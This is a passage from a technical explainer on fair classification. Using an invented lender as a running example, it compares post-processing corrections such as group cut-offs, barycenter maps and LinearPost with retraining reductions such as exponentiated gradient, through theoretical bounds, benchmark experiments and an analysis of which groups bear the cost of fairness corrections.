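Suppose the invented lender's usual scores are Bayes scores, but a vendor sells it only the group averages, 0.6 for the larger group and 0.4 for the smaller. With only these averages, the most accurate way to satisfy demographic parity is to approve everyone, which gives an error rate of 45%. That is 16.25 points above the 28.75% error rate of the Bayes scores without the parity constraint. The constraint accounts for only 0.94 of those points, and the lost information accounts for the other 15.31.

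### How good the base predictor has to be

For equalized odds, Hardt and colleagues proved that a nearly optimal base score leads to a nearly optimal fair rule. They measure the distance between the base score $\hat R$ and the Bayes score $R^*$ within each combination of group and outcome:

$$d_K(\hat R,R^*)=\max_{a,y}\,\sup_t\left|P(\hat R>t\mid A=a,Y=y)-P(R^*>t\mid A=a,Y=y)\right|.$$

If no mistake costs more than 1, some rule $\hat Y$ that uses only the base score and the group satisfies equalized odds and has an expected cost of at most

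$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\hat Y,Y)\le \mathbb{E}\,\ell(Y^*,Y)+2\sqrt2\,d_K(\hat R,R^*),$$

where $\ell$ is the cost of a mistake and $Y^*$ is the best rule under equalized odds. The same bound holds for equal opportunity.

The proof compares the two scores' ROC curves. At any cut-off, their true positive rates differ by at most $d_K$, and so do their false positive rates. The base score can therefore give each group error rates close to those of $Y^*$. These rates may differ slightly between groups, but approving or refusing some people at random, regardless of score, brings the groups to a common point nearby. Since the expected loss is linear in the error rates, these small changes increase it only slightly.

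With $d_K=0.02$, the bound on extra error is 5.7 percentage points. The constant is loose. With two groups and equal costs, tracking each error rate separately in the same argument gives a bound of $d_K$, or 2 percentage points.

For demographic parity with known groups, Xian and colleagues bound the avoidable error by the average distance between the base predictor's class probabilities $f$ and the true ones $f^*$:

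$$0\le \mathrm{err}(\bar h)-\mathrm{err}^*_{\alpha}\le \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(X,A)-f^*(X,A)\rVert_1.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the corrected classifier, and $\mathrm{err}^*_\alpha$ is the lowest error of any rule that keeps the gap within $\alpha$. The distance sums the errors in all the class probabilities. With two classes, a score that is off by 0.03 for repayment is also off by 0.03 for default, so the bound is twice the average error in the score.

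If we estimate a rule's error rate by treating the base scores as true probabilities, the estimate is wrong by at most the average error in the scores. The factor of two arises because the best fair rule may look worse than it is by up to that amount, while the rule we choose may look better than it is by up to the same amount. Errors in the scores do not prevent parity, which depends only on the outputs.

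The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound. In the earlier example, where members of the smaller group were 10 points more likely to repay than their scores indicated, the average error in the scores was 2.5 points. The bound allowed a loss of 5 points, but the actual loss was 0.08 points. Errors in scores reduce accuracy only if they change decisions, and most of the changed decisions were close calls.

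### What recalibration can repair

A base score can differ from the Bayes score because it is miscalibrated or because it has lost information. Let $u(s,a)$ be the true repayment rate among members of group $a$ with base score $s$. For squared error, the two kinds of loss add up exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}(f-r^*)^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}(f-u)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}(u-r^*)^2}_{\text{lost information}}.$$

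Recalibration replaces each score $s$ with $u(s,a)$, which a lender can estimate from recorded outcomes in each group. Xian and colleagues show that when recalibration is exact, their correction is the most accurate fair rule that uses only the base score and the group.

Suppose a vendor mistakenly halves every score in the invented lender's smaller group. The order within the group stays the same, so a correction for demographic parity still approves its most creditworthy members. But the correction sets the approval rate for both groups at 50% instead of 56.25%, which raises the error rate from 29.69% to 30.00%, an increase that recalibrating the scores removes.

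Under equalized odds, the same mistake, halving a group's scores, wouldn't reduce accuracy. The method of Hardt and colleagues draws each group's ROC curve from recorded outcomes, and halving the scores doesn't change that curve. Recalibration wouldn't help the lender that bought only group averages, because those averages are already calibrated.

### A base model that discards the wrong feature

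Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a case where correction does no better than a coin toss although an accurate fair rule exists. Half of all people have a positive outcome. The group and a single feature, each coded 0 or 1, both predict the outcome, and the group is slightly more reliable. In one version, the group matches the outcome for 90% of people and the feature matches it for 80%. Among people with the same outcome, the two are independent. In lending terms, the four kinds of applicant are:

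| Group | Feature | Share of applicants | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 97.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 13% | 69.2% |
| 0 | 1 | 13% | 30.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 37% | 2.7% |

Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate classifier approves everyone in group 1 and refuses everyone in group 0, with an error rate of 10%. Its output is the same as the group label, so a correction that uses only the output and the group must give all members of a group the same chance of approval. Equalized odds then requires that chance to be the same for both groups, which raises the error rate to 50%. Training under the constraint would instead find the rule that approves everyone whose feature is 1, which satisfies equalized odds exactly and has an error rate of 20%.

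The correction fails here because the base predictor outputs only a yes-or-no answer. If it output the four probabilities in the table, the method of Hardt and colleagues could set one cut-off between 69.2% and 97.3% and the other between 2.7% and 30.8%. This would recover the fair rule with a 20% error rate.

Even when the base model outputs probabilities, correcting it can be less accurate than retraining if the model class is too small. In another version of the example, the base predictor minimizes squared error but must be a linear model with only one input. Using the group gives a squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.16 for the feature, so the model uses the group and predicts 0.9 for everyone in group 1 and 0.1 for everyone in group 0. Correcting these scores for equalized odds leaves a constant prediction of 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. Training with the equalized odds constraint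 would choose the feature instead and reach 0.16.

Correcting costs more accuracy than retraining here because each model can use only one input. The Bayes score uses both, so it lies outside the model class, and the most accurate model in the class ignores the feature that a fair rule needs. This doesn't contradict Hardt and colleagues' theorem, because $d_K$ is 0.8 in this example and the bound permits any loss at that distance. Woodworth and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models whose total weight size is limited.

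The failure would disappear if the base score rose even slightly with the feature in each group, because a correction could then place its cut-offs between the two values and recover the 20% rule. The risk is therefore greatest for users with very simple scorecards, heavily regularized models, or vendors that supply only decisions. Cruz and Hardt saw no sign of these counterexamples in their tabular data, possibly because methods such as gradient boosting come close to the Bayes score there.

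### Closing the gap with multicalibration

Globus-Harris and colleagues showed that a base predictor can avoid this failure without being close to the Bayes score. It has to be multicalibrated, meaning that its scores are right on average within many subsets of people as well as within each group. If a rule $c$ selects some of the people with score $v$, their average outcome should still be close to $v$:

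$$\sum_v P(f=v,\,c=1)\,\left|v-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f=v,\,c=1]\right|\le\alpha.$$

This must hold for every group, for every rule in the class $\mathcal H$ that constrained training would search, and for every combination of a group and a rule. If groups overlap, the cut-off rules the correction might use must also meet a further condition.

The one-input model above violates the condition. Among the people it scores at 0.9, only 69.2% of those whose feature is 0 repay. A multicalibrated model would have to give these people a lower score than others in their group, and the correction could then treat them differently.

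For constraints on false positive rates, the corrected model's error exceeds that of the best fair rule in $\mathcal H$ by at most

$$5\alpha+4\sqrt\alpha.$$

Multicalibration lets the scores reliably estimate the errors and false positives of every rule in $\mathcal H$, so the estimated performance of the best fair rule in the class is close to its actual performance. The correction finds a rule whose estimated performance is at least as good. The condition on cut-off rules ensures that this rule's actual performance is also close to its estimate.

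The gap disappears as $\alpha$ approaches zero, but the bound is small only when multicalibration is very accurate. It allows 45 points of extra error at $\alpha=0.01$ and still about 4 points at $\alpha=0.0001$.

Multicalibrating a model also requires the applicants' files, their outcomes, and about as much data and computation as training one fair model. Multicalibration suits a developer who wants to use one base model with many fairness constraints. A lender that receives only a vendor's scores can't do it, so it doesn't protect that lender from the failure that Woodworth and colleagues describe.

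### Further losses in barycenter methods

If yes-or-no decisions must satisfy exact demographic parity, requiring parity at every threshold does not make them any less accurate. But it makes scores far from the cut-off less accurate, which matters if a lender also uses the scores to set interest rates.

Parity at every threshold is also harder to verify. With 500 ranking files per group, the expected gap between groups is about 2.5 points at a fixed cut-off in the middle of the distribution, but the largest gap across all cut-offs averages 5.5 points. Reducing that average to 2.5 points would take almost five times as many files.

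Ranks estimated from a small group are less accurate. If the invented lender had only 50 ranking files from its smaller group, that group's approval rate would typically miss its target by about 7 percentage points. The overall error rate would change by only about half a percentage point, in either direction. The harm is mostly to fairness, but a lender that guards against it by demanding a smaller gap also loses accuracy.

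Tied scores lose accuracy that jitter can't restore, because jitter separates tied people at random, not by who is more likely to repay. Suppose the lender's vendor replaces the scores with three grades, each given to a third of each group. The best rule under demographic parity then approves the top two grades and has an error rate of 30.56%, compared with 29.69% with the original scores. A reduction using the same grades loses just as much accuracy, because the grades omit differences that the original scores contained.

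### Further losses in reductions

When a reduction retrains the model, its guarantee assumes a perfect learner. If the learner misses the best classifier's total cost by up to $\kappa$ in each round, the guarantee of Agarwal and colleagues becomes

$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(\hat Q)+Bv\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(Q)+2\nu+\kappa,$$

where $v$ is the extra violation, $B$ the cap on the prices and $\nu$ the tolerance in the stopping test. A learner that falls 3 points short can therefore add 3 points to the final error rate, and running more rounds won't remove them.

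The constrained problem can remain hard even when a surrogate such as the hinge loss replaces the error rate. Under an assumption from complexity theory, Woodworth and colleagues proved that even approximately matching the hinge loss of the best linear model whose decisions satisfy equalized odds can take exponential time in the worst case. Real data may be much easier, but no general-purpose learner can guarantee an efficient solution.

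A coarse grid search over penalties can lose both accuracy and fairness. The invented lender needs a penalty of 0.075 on the gap in approval rates to reach exact parity, with an error rate of 29.69%. If it tries only multiples of 0.1, a penalty of 0 leaves the original 25-point gap. A penalty of 0.1 overshoots, so the smaller group's approval rate ends up 8.3 points higher than the larger group's, and the error rate is 30.42%. A step of 0.02 would reduce the gap to 1.7 points.

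Capping the penalties for unfairness mainly reduces fairness, because the reduction leaves a gap between groups when closing it would require a penalty above the cap. Globus-Harris and colleagues derived bounds for their version, which runs on finished scores. With a cap of $C$, the error exceeds that of the best fair rule by at most $2/C$, and the violation, weighted by group size, exceeds the permitted amount by at most $1/C+2/C^2$. For $C=10$, these limits are 20 and 12 percentage points. For $C=100$, they fall to 2 points and about 1 point, but the number of rounds in the proof rises from about 300,000 to 250 billion. These are worst cases, and each round takes little computation because it only evaluates cut-offs.

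### Fairness that does not carry over to new people

A model can satisfy a fairness constraint on its training data and violate it on new people. *FIFA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trained image classifiers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The gap between training and test data was more than ten times as large for the violation of equalized odds as for the error rate.

A reduction can fail to enforce equalized odds when the model is very flexible. A neural network that classifies every training record correctly has an error rate of zero in every group, so it satisfies equalized odds perfectly on those records. The reduction then has no violation to penalize and returns an unconstrained model, whose error rates on new people may differ greatly between groups. A reduction can still penalize violations of demographic parity, because even a perfect classifier violates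 it when the groups' outcome rates differ.

Rare combinations of group and outcome make the problem worse. Deng and colleagues derive a bound in which each combination contributes less as it gains records and as its margin grows, where the margin is how far the correct answer's score exceeds the next highest. Their remedy changes the training loss to require larger margins for rarer combinations, which moves the decision boundary away from them. Developers can add it to existing methods for fair training.

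Woodworth and colleagues propose combining retraining with post-processing by training a classifier under an approximate fairness constraint on half of the data, then correcting its decisions on the other half. With constrained training alone, the upper bound on the fairness violation for new people grows with the complexity of the model class, and they construct a case in which the actual violation grows too. The correction sets only four probabilities, so it can overfit only slightly.

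The correction also loses little accuracy if the first stage has mostly worked. If a classifier's true violation of equalized odds is $\alpha$, removing it adds at most $\alpha$ to the error rate, so correcting a 3-point violation lowers accuracy by at most 3 points. The correction needs fresh records, because an overfitted model's violations would not show up in its training records at this stage either.

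### Why strict tolerances are costly

In LinearPost, the method of Xian and Zhao, errors in the predicted group probabilities become more costly as the permitted gap $\alpha$ shrinks. If $\varepsilon_g$ measures the group predictor's error and no mistake costs more than 1, the extra error is at most

$$2\min\left(1-\alpha,\ \frac{\varepsilon_g}{\alpha+\varepsilon_g}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon_g=0.001$, this is about 2 points when the permitted gap is 10 points, and 18 when the permitted gap is 1 point.

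To see where the ratio comes from, suppose the best fair rule has a true gap of $\alpha$, but faulty group predictions make the gap look like $\alpha+\varepsilon_g$. The linear program excludes this rule, but it still allows a lottery that applies the rule with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+\varepsilon_g)$ and otherwise gives everyone the same answer, which reduces the apparent gap to $\alpha$. The lottery therefore decides a share $\varepsilon_g/(\alpha+\varepsilon_g)$ of cases without looking at the applicant. This share is small when $\alpha$ is much larger than $\varepsilon_g$, but it can be close to one when $\alpha$ is close to zero. Xian and Zhao give an example in which the loss grows at this rate.

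For demographic parity with known groups, no accuracy is lost to errors in predicting group membership. Errors in the predicted cost of each decision add at most their average total size to the loss, however strict the fairness tolerance. Under equalized odds, the outcome is part of each group's definition, so errors in the score become errors in group membership, and a strict tolerance magnifies their effect.

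Sampling error can have the same effect. One term in Xian and Zhao's bound for finite data is inversely proportional to both the permitted gap $\alpha$ and the smallest group's share, so reducing the gap from 5 points to 1 makes that term five times as large.

The table matches each avoidable loss with the methods it affects and a possible remedy.

| Source of loss | Methods affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
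| Base predictor omits information that a fair rule needs | Barycenter methods and reductions on finished scores | Retrain, multicalibrate, or let the correction use the full file |
| Miscalibration within groups | Barycenter methods, and reductions that calculate costs from scores | Recalibrate each group with recorded outcomes |
| Parity at every threshold when only one matters | Barycenter methods | Constrain only the thresholds in use |
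| Small groups | Both families | Collect more files from those groups or allow a larger gap |
| Tied scores | Barycenter methods and reductions on finished scores | Obtain finer scores |
| Imperfect learner or surrogate loss | Reductions that retrain | Use a stronger learner, then correct its outputs |
| Coarse grid of prices | Reductions that use grid search | Search more finely near the best price, or accept a random mixture |
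| Low cap on prices or too few rounds | Both uses of reductions | Raise the cap and check how much either player could still gain |
| Constraint holds only on training data | Mainly reductions that retrain flexible models | Correct on fresh data, or require larger margins for rare combinations |
| Strict tolerance with uncertain group membership | LinearPost without group labels, or for equalized odds | Calibrate the group predictor or allow a larger gap |

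## Which method does better in experiments?

No experiment has shown that either family is better in general. On tabular data, when a decision rule may use each person's group, group-specific cut-offs applied to the most accurate available scores have matched or beaten reductions that retrain the model. When the rule can't use the group, retraining has sometimes produced more accurate decisions, but post-processing has usually reached smaller gaps between groups. The most direct test of a barycenter method against a reduction measured the two at different levels of disparity, so it doesn't show which is more accurate at the same level.

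### Barycenter scores against a reduction

In 2020 Chzhen and colleagues compared their barycenter method with the reduction for numerical predictions that Agarwal, Dudík and Wu had published a year earlier. Both used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The reduction trained new forests under the fairness constraint, while the barycenter method corrected the predictions of an already trained forest. Of the five data sets, one covered crime rates in American communities, and the others covered grades at law schools, among young Americans in a labor survey, at two Portuguese schools, and in the first semester at one university.

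The researchers split each data set at random 30 times, using 70% of the records for training and 30% for testing. They measured disparity by the largest gap between the groups' cumulative distributions, which is 0 under parity and 1 when the groups' scores don't overlap. Their preprint of June 2020 gives these averages:

| Data set | Squared error: uncorrected | Squared error: reduction | Squared error: barycenter | Disparity: uncorrected | Disparity: reduction | Disparity: barycenter |
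|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Law school | 0.046 | 0.050 | 0.064 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Labor survey | 0.055 | 0.065 | 0.070 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Portuguese schools | 3.59 | 3.87 | 4.18 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| University | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

On every data set, the reduction was more accurate and the barycenter method was fairer. On average, the barycenter method had about 12% more error and 53% less disparity. The tuning procedure allowed this because, for each method, it kept the settings whose error was within 10% of the lowest, then picked the one with the least disparity. The researchers didn't compare the two methods at the same level of disparity. They ran the reduction using prototype code that its designers had shared.

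A rough calculation can compare the methods at equal disparity, assuming that the barycenter method moves the scores only part of the way to the barycenter, that disparity falls in proportion to the distance moved, and that the added error grows with the square of that distance. To match the reduction's disparity on the crime data, the scores would move about 86% of the way, and the squared error would be about 0.030, against the reduction's 0.029. On the same assumptions, the barycenter method's error would be 4% or 5% higher than the reduction's on the labor survey, Portuguese and university data, and 14% higher on the law school data. The errors typically varied by about 10% between splits, so only the law school difference is larger than that variation.

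Much of that difference probably comes from tuning or fitting rather than from enforcing parity. The uncorrected disparity on the law school data was only 0.11, yet the barycenter raised the squared error by 0.018. If the forest's scores are calibrated within groups, a disparity that small can add so much error only if the two groups' predicted grades are at least 0.65 apart at some ranks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and predicted grades rarely differ that much.

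Some of the disparity figures are also puzzling. With about 195 Portuguese students in the test set, chance would leave an average gap of about 0.12 between boys and girls even under a perfectly fair rule, but the table reports 0.02 for the barycenter. A test on new people is very unlikely to produce an average that low, unless the correction used the test data to estimate ranks or the researchers measured the gap in some other way. On the crime data, chance would leave a gap of about 0.07, so the barycenter's 0.08 is close to the lowest value such a test can show.

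The group-blind correction of Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan did at least as well as the same reduction. This is some evidence that retraining is not generally better, but the correction is different from the barycenter map that Chzhen and colleagues tested.

### Early tests on decisions

Barycenter methods and group cut-offs can lead to the same decisions under demographic parity, so tests that compare group cut-offs with retraining are also evidence about barycenter methods.

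Agarwal and colleagues ran the first such test of their own reduction in 2018. They compared exponentiated gradient with the group cut-offs of Hardt and colleagues and with two older methods that change the training data, reweighting and relabeling. Reweighting gives some records more influence, and relabeling switches the recorded outcomes of people close to the decision boundary. The tasks were to predict high income, re-arrest, passing the bar exam and, from a Dutch census, having a prestigious occupation. The data sets ranged from about 8,000 to 60,000 records. Every method could use each person's group both in training and in later decisions.

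The base models were logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors of the trees before it. Agarwal and colleagues ran the reduction with tolerances from 0.1 to 10 percentage points and drew a curve through the results. They found that:

- almost every method could remove much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census, where the error rate rose the most in relative terms;
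- relabeling often lost more accuracy than necessary, and reweighting often left a substantial gap;
- group cut-offs brought the gap to a level that the test couldn't distinguish from zero, but sometimes with more errors than the reduction made at a similar gap;
- the reduction matched or beat the other methods in general, within statistical uncertainty.

Grid search sometimes missed the smallest gaps between groups on the training data, but it did almost as well as exponentiated gradient on the test data.

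Retraining's advantage over group cut-offs is weak evidence in its favor. The researchers held the cut-offs to exact equality, so they compared a single trade-off between accuracy and fairness with a whole curve of trade-offs for retraining. They also fitted the cut-offs to the training records, on which a flexible base model's scores tend to be overconfident. Some test sets were also small. With about 1,980 COMPAS test records, an error rate of around one third is uncertain by about two percentage points either way, which could hide a modest difference between methods.

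### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt designed a much larger test to address two of these problems. They used a linear program to give post-processing the same permitted gap as the other methods. They also separated the quality of a model's scores from the quality of its fairness correction by introducing unprocessing, which takes a model trained to be fair and chooses new group cut-offs for accuracy alone. This shows how accurate the model's scores would be without the fairness constraint.

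The invented lender's rule for demographic parity has cut-offs of 0.55 and 0.35 and an error rate of 29.69%. Unprocessing moves both cut-offs back to 0.50, and the error rate falls to 28.75%. Suppose a rival fair model has an error rate of 29.2%. If unprocessing lowers its error rate to 28.2%, the rival has better scores, and the lender could do as well by taking those scores and choosing its own fair cut-offs. If the rival's error rate stays above 28.75% after unprocessing, its fair training has achieved a lower error rate under demographic parity than group cut-offs on the lender's scores could.

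For each data set, the experiment had five steps:

1. Train 1,000 models on 60% of the records. They came from 20 combinations of learner and fairness method, with 50 random settings for each.
2. Unprocess every model on a validation set of 20%.
3. Pick the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, ignoring fairness.
4. Choose group cut-offs for that model's scores at each permitted gap in error rates.
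5. Compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on the last 20%.

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models across 11 scenarios. Ten scenarios came from five tasks using American census data, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records per task. The tasks were to predict income, employment, public health coverage, commuting time and whether someone had moved, and each was run once with four racial groups and once with the two largest. The eleventh scenario used a medical survey with about 49,000 records. The learners were gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The fairness methods included exponentiated gradient, grid search and FairGBM, a version of gradient boosting with built-in fairness constraints.

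In every scenario, applying group cut-offs to the most accurate model matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. Exponentiated gradient and FairGBM did best among the other methods. When Cruz and Hardt unprocessed the models from these two methods on the income task, the models' results overlapped with those of ordinary models, so fair training had changed the decisions much more than the information in the scores.

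Among the five census tasks with four groups, plain gradient boosting was the most accurate model for income and health coverage. For the other three, the most accurate model combined gradient boosting with a fairness method. For predicting moves, that method was grid search. For commuting time and employment, it was a pre-processing method that removes correlations with the group, although one figure caption lists grid search for employment. A lender that never tries these methods could therefore miss the best scores.

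But this doesn't show that fair training generally improves scores. Five of the six kinds of boosted model used a fairness method, so one of those five would often come first even if all six were equally good. Some of these methods also use far more computing power than the base model, and Cruz and Hardt suggest this may explain part of their accuracy.

The tenfold training time of exponentiated gradient was measured on the two main tasks. On other data sets, both reductions took 10 to 100 times as long to fit as gradient boosting alone. Each reduction job also needed 64 gigabytes of memory, compared with at least 16 for other jobs. Solving the linear program for the cut-offs usually took a few seconds.

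Some scenarios were easy. With two racial groups, ordinary models already had gaps in error rates below 10 points on four of the five census tasks, and below 1 point on two of them. The four-group income task was a better test because the most accurate model started with a gap of 38 points. Results on the medical survey were consistent with the census results, but their confidence intervals were wide.

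The experiment also doesn't cover a lender that has only one finished model. Cruz and Hardt could choose the best of 1,000 models, while a vendor's model may be much worse than the best available. They assumed that the lender knows each person's group, and they tested only tabular data and equalized odds, so their result doesn't apply to images, text or scores that must satisfy parity at every threshold.

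### Decisions without the group

Xian and Zhao tested LinearPost against reductions in the group-blind setting, where the rule has to estimate each person's group. The binary tasks used an income data set with about 49,000 records, COMPAS data on 5,278 defendants, and a census data set with 1.66 million records. They imposed demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds, varied the tolerance, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Post-processing methods had to split their records between training the predictor and correcting it, whereas the reduction could train on all of them.

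Retraining sometimes gave higher accuracy, but in most cases it couldn't make gaps as small as post-processing could. A lender that would accept a moderate gap might therefore prefer a retrained model, while one that needs a very small gap would often do better with LinearPost.

Xian and Zhao attribute the result mainly to the reduction's optimization problem being harder to solve than LinearPost's linear program. They ran the reduction for 50 rounds, the default in AIF360, another open-source fairness toolkit. More rounds or a stronger learner might produce smaller gaps, but the reduction already took the longest to run in the experiment.

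When LinearPost was set to permit almost no gap on the sample, the gap on new people wasn't always close to zero. Accuracy also fell more steeply as the permitted gap shrank. Calibrating the predictors first often improved fairness, accuracy or both, but not on every data set. Another post-processing method, which searches a grid of weights using labeled records, sometimes reached smaller gaps but took much longer to run.

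In the experiments, models that could use group membership generally predicted outcomes more accurately than group-blind models but had larger gaps between groups before correction. After correction, their gaps were usually smaller than those of the group-blind models, because the method did not have to estimate who belonged to which group.

### Text and tasks with many classes

There is less evidence from text. Xian and Zhao used about 393,000 online biographies to predict which of 28 occupations each person had, with gender as the group. Their base model was BERT, a 2018 language model that is small by current standards. Equalized odds involves 3,136 constraints on this task because it compares how often each occupation is predicted for each true occupation.

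The comparison left out the reduction because the version available to it handles only two classes. Adversarial training, the main retraining method in the comparison, was unstable and generally failed to reach the smallest gaps. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extended exponentiated gradient to more than two classes, which makes a direct comparison on such tasks possible.

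The biographies do allow a comparison between two post-processing methods, LinearPost and FairProjection. FairProjection, published in 2022, makes the smallest change to a model's class probabilities that satisfies the fairness condition, measured by a statistical divergence rather than by the number of wrong decisions. LinearPost had the better trade-off in most cases, especially with many classes, and FairProjection ran out of memory on tasks with equalized odds and more than two classes.

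The earlier linear program that finds a barycenter of the decisions had also outperformed FairProjection under demographic parity. With logistic regression as the base model, it gave better trade-offs on both the biographies and census data with five racial groups and five income bands. It did not eliminate the gap on these harder tasks, probably because the smallest groups had too few records. These results favor methods that minimize decision errors directly, but they provide little evidence about retraining.

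### When a correction makes the gap wider

Group cut-offs can fail to meet even the fairness criterion they target. In September 2026, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested Fairlearn's cut-off method in eight evaluations from seven independent sources, including lending, criminal justice, healthcare and education. The correction narrowed the gap in positive decisions in nine of the 14 pairs of model and data set where it started above 20 points, but widened it in three of the four pairs where it started below 5 points.

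All five failures among the large gaps reversed either when groups below a minimum size were ignored or when the cut-offs were fitted on records that the base model had not seen. Small samples and overconfident training scores therefore explain the failures better than the use of group cut-offs does.

Sampling error can also explain why a nearly fair model gets worse. With 500 files from each group, a correction can easily widen a gap that began at 1 point. A lender should therefore check that the original gap is larger than the sampling error before correcting it. Four pairs are too few to set a general threshold.

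Fairlearn's cut-off method, like its reduction, makes some decisions at random. In these tests, the cut-off method's output changed between otherwise identical runs until the researcher fixed a separate seed in each of the 22 prediction calls.

Poor training data affects reductions too. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) trained models on artificial records generated with differential privacy. Exponentiated gradient consistently reduced disparity, though less than pre-processing and post-processing did, and kept most of the models' usefulness. Grid search gave no reliable improvement. In LinearPost's tests, which used different data and methods, retraining also kept more accuracy while post-processing removed more of the gap.

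### How scoring changes the ranking

Benchmarks often define disparity differently, so their figures are hard to combine. For the invented lender's uncorrected rule, Xian and Zhao would measure a gap of 25 points. Agarwal and colleagues, who compare each group with the whole population, would measure 18.75 points. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, divide this 18.75-point difference by the overall approval rate of 56.25%, which gives 33%.

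Their benchmark is meant to make such choices explicit. It covers ten methods and seven definitions of fairness, and it measures disparity separately for scores and for decisions. The distinction matters because exponentiated gradient and group cut-offs are both designed to make fair decisions, so measuring disparity in their scores tests them on something they weren't designed to equalize. The benchmark includes both methods but no barycenter method.

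How groups are defined can also change the result. Testing race and sex separately may show no disparity even if Black women fare much worse than everyone else. Testing every combination would reveal the disparity, but the groups are smaller, so the measurements are noisier. Defrance and colleagues therefore evaluate each method with two groups, with combined groups, and with several attributes considered one at a time.

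A single score for accuracy and fairness can hide large losses. Vancompernolle Vromman, Courtain and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Post-Processing in Supervised Classification*, introduced optimal swapping, which changes selected decisions until the groups' approval rates are close enough. In tests with five data sets and five classifiers, it had the best trade-off by their measure, which combines accuracy $\mathrm{ACC}$ and the approval gap $\mathrm{DP}$:

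$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{ACC}\,(1-\mathrm{DP})}{\mathrm{ACC}+(1-\mathrm{DP})}.$$

The invented lender's original rule has an accuracy of 71.25% and a gap of 25 points, and it scores 0.73 on this measure. A rule with perfect parity would score 0.75 even if its accuracy were only 60%. Because the lender can reach parity with an accuracy of 70.3%, a method can score well and still make unnecessary errors. Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues compared swapping with two older methods, from 2009 and 2012, but not with a barycenter method or a reduction.

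A method can also look good because an experiment reports only the fairness criterion that the method corrects. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compared exponentiated gradient with reweighting and several post-processing methods. The methods that reduced one measure of unfairness tended to increase another. The same models, on the same data, may therefore rank differently by demographic parity than by error rates.

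Most of these experiments also measure accuracy against the same kind of records that the models trained on. If those records understate what one group can do, a correction may seem to reduce accuracy even when it improves decisions. *ABCFair* includes one data set that can reveal this error, with 856 records of both people's guesses about how students would perform and the students' actual results. Models train on the guesses, and the benchmark tests their predictions against the results, which are probably less biased. Such data sets are rare and usually small, so this error could also affect the larger comparisons of group cut-offs and reductions.

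## Who bears the cost of the correction?

An error rate averaged over all applicants hides whose decisions changed. When the invented lender imposes demographic parity, its error rate rises by less than one percentage point. But for every 1,000 applicants, about 47 people in the larger group lose a loan and about 47 in the smaller group gain one. The kinds of mistake change too:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Larger group, before | Larger group, after | Smaller group, before | Smaller group, after |
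|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 469 | 422 | 94 | 141 |
| Good payers refused | 98 | 123 | 39 | 19 |
| Defaulters approved | 117 | 95 | 33 | 60 |
| Error rate within the group | 28.75% | 29.06% | 28.75% | 31.56% |

Three quarters of the extra mistakes concern members of the smaller group, but the group isn't necessarily worse off. About 20 more of its members who would repay get loans, and so do 27 more who would default. The lender loses money on those defaults, and the borrowers may be left with debt and a damaged credit record. In the larger group, the lender turns away 25 more people who would have repaid.

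Which kind of wrong prediction does more harm depends on how the predictions are used. In a college's early warning system, a wrong prediction of success leaves a struggling student off advisers' lists, while a wrong prediction of failure uses up a scarce appointment. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used 168,550 student records from an Ontario college to build a stand-in for a vendor's early warning system, and then tested six corrections of its outputs, none of which was a barycenter map or a reduction. The corrections moved these mistakes between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favored groups that were already ahead, because the researchers' code used group size to identify the disadvantaged group.

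### Why the smaller group's scores move further

A barycenter map doesn't assume that small groups are disadvantaged, but group size does determine how far each group's scores move. Suppose two groups' scores differ by $d$ at some rank, and the larger group has a share $p$ of the population. If the larger group moves by $x$, the smaller must move by $d-x$, and the average squared change is

$$p\,x^2+(1-p)(d-x)^2.$$

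This is smallest when $x=(1-p)d$, so each group's scores move by the gap times the other group's share. For the lender, that is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 for the larger group and 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 for the smaller. If the smaller group made up only 1% of applicants, its scores would move by 0.198 and everyone else's by 0.002. A very small group's scores therefore change by almost the whole gap, rising if they were lower and falling if they were higher.

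In the salary example of Chzhen and colleagues, the larger group pays for the smaller group's raises when the larger group is better paid. If 25% of people are in the smaller group and earn $40,000 each, and the other 75% earn $60,000 each, everyone would receive $55,000 after the correction. Three people would each lose $5,000 for every one who gained $15,000.

An employer can't always divide the cost this way. The US Equal Pay Act, for instance, forbids employers from cutting anyone's wages to correct unlawful pay differences between men and women. Raising the lower salaries to $60,000 instead would increase this employer's payroll by about 9%.

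### What the barycenter map protects

The correction keeps people in the same order within each group, but it can change the order between people from different groups. Two of the lender's applicants may both have a 50% chance of repaying, but the one from the larger group gets a corrected score of 0.45 and is refused, while the one from the smaller group gets 0.65 and receives a loan.

The corrected scores are also miscalibrated within each group. Among people with a corrected score of 0.6, 65% of the larger group and 45% of the smaller would repay. Their combined repayment rate is 60%, so the score is accurate for the pool of applicants but not for either group. A barycenter of calibrated scores weighted by group size is always accurate for the pool, because the corrected score at each rank is the weighted average of the groups' true repayment rates. A lender that also set interest rates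 by the corrected score would overcharge the larger group for its risk and undercharge the smaller. A lender that changed only the cut-offs could approve the same people and still price loans by the original scores.

### Levelling down

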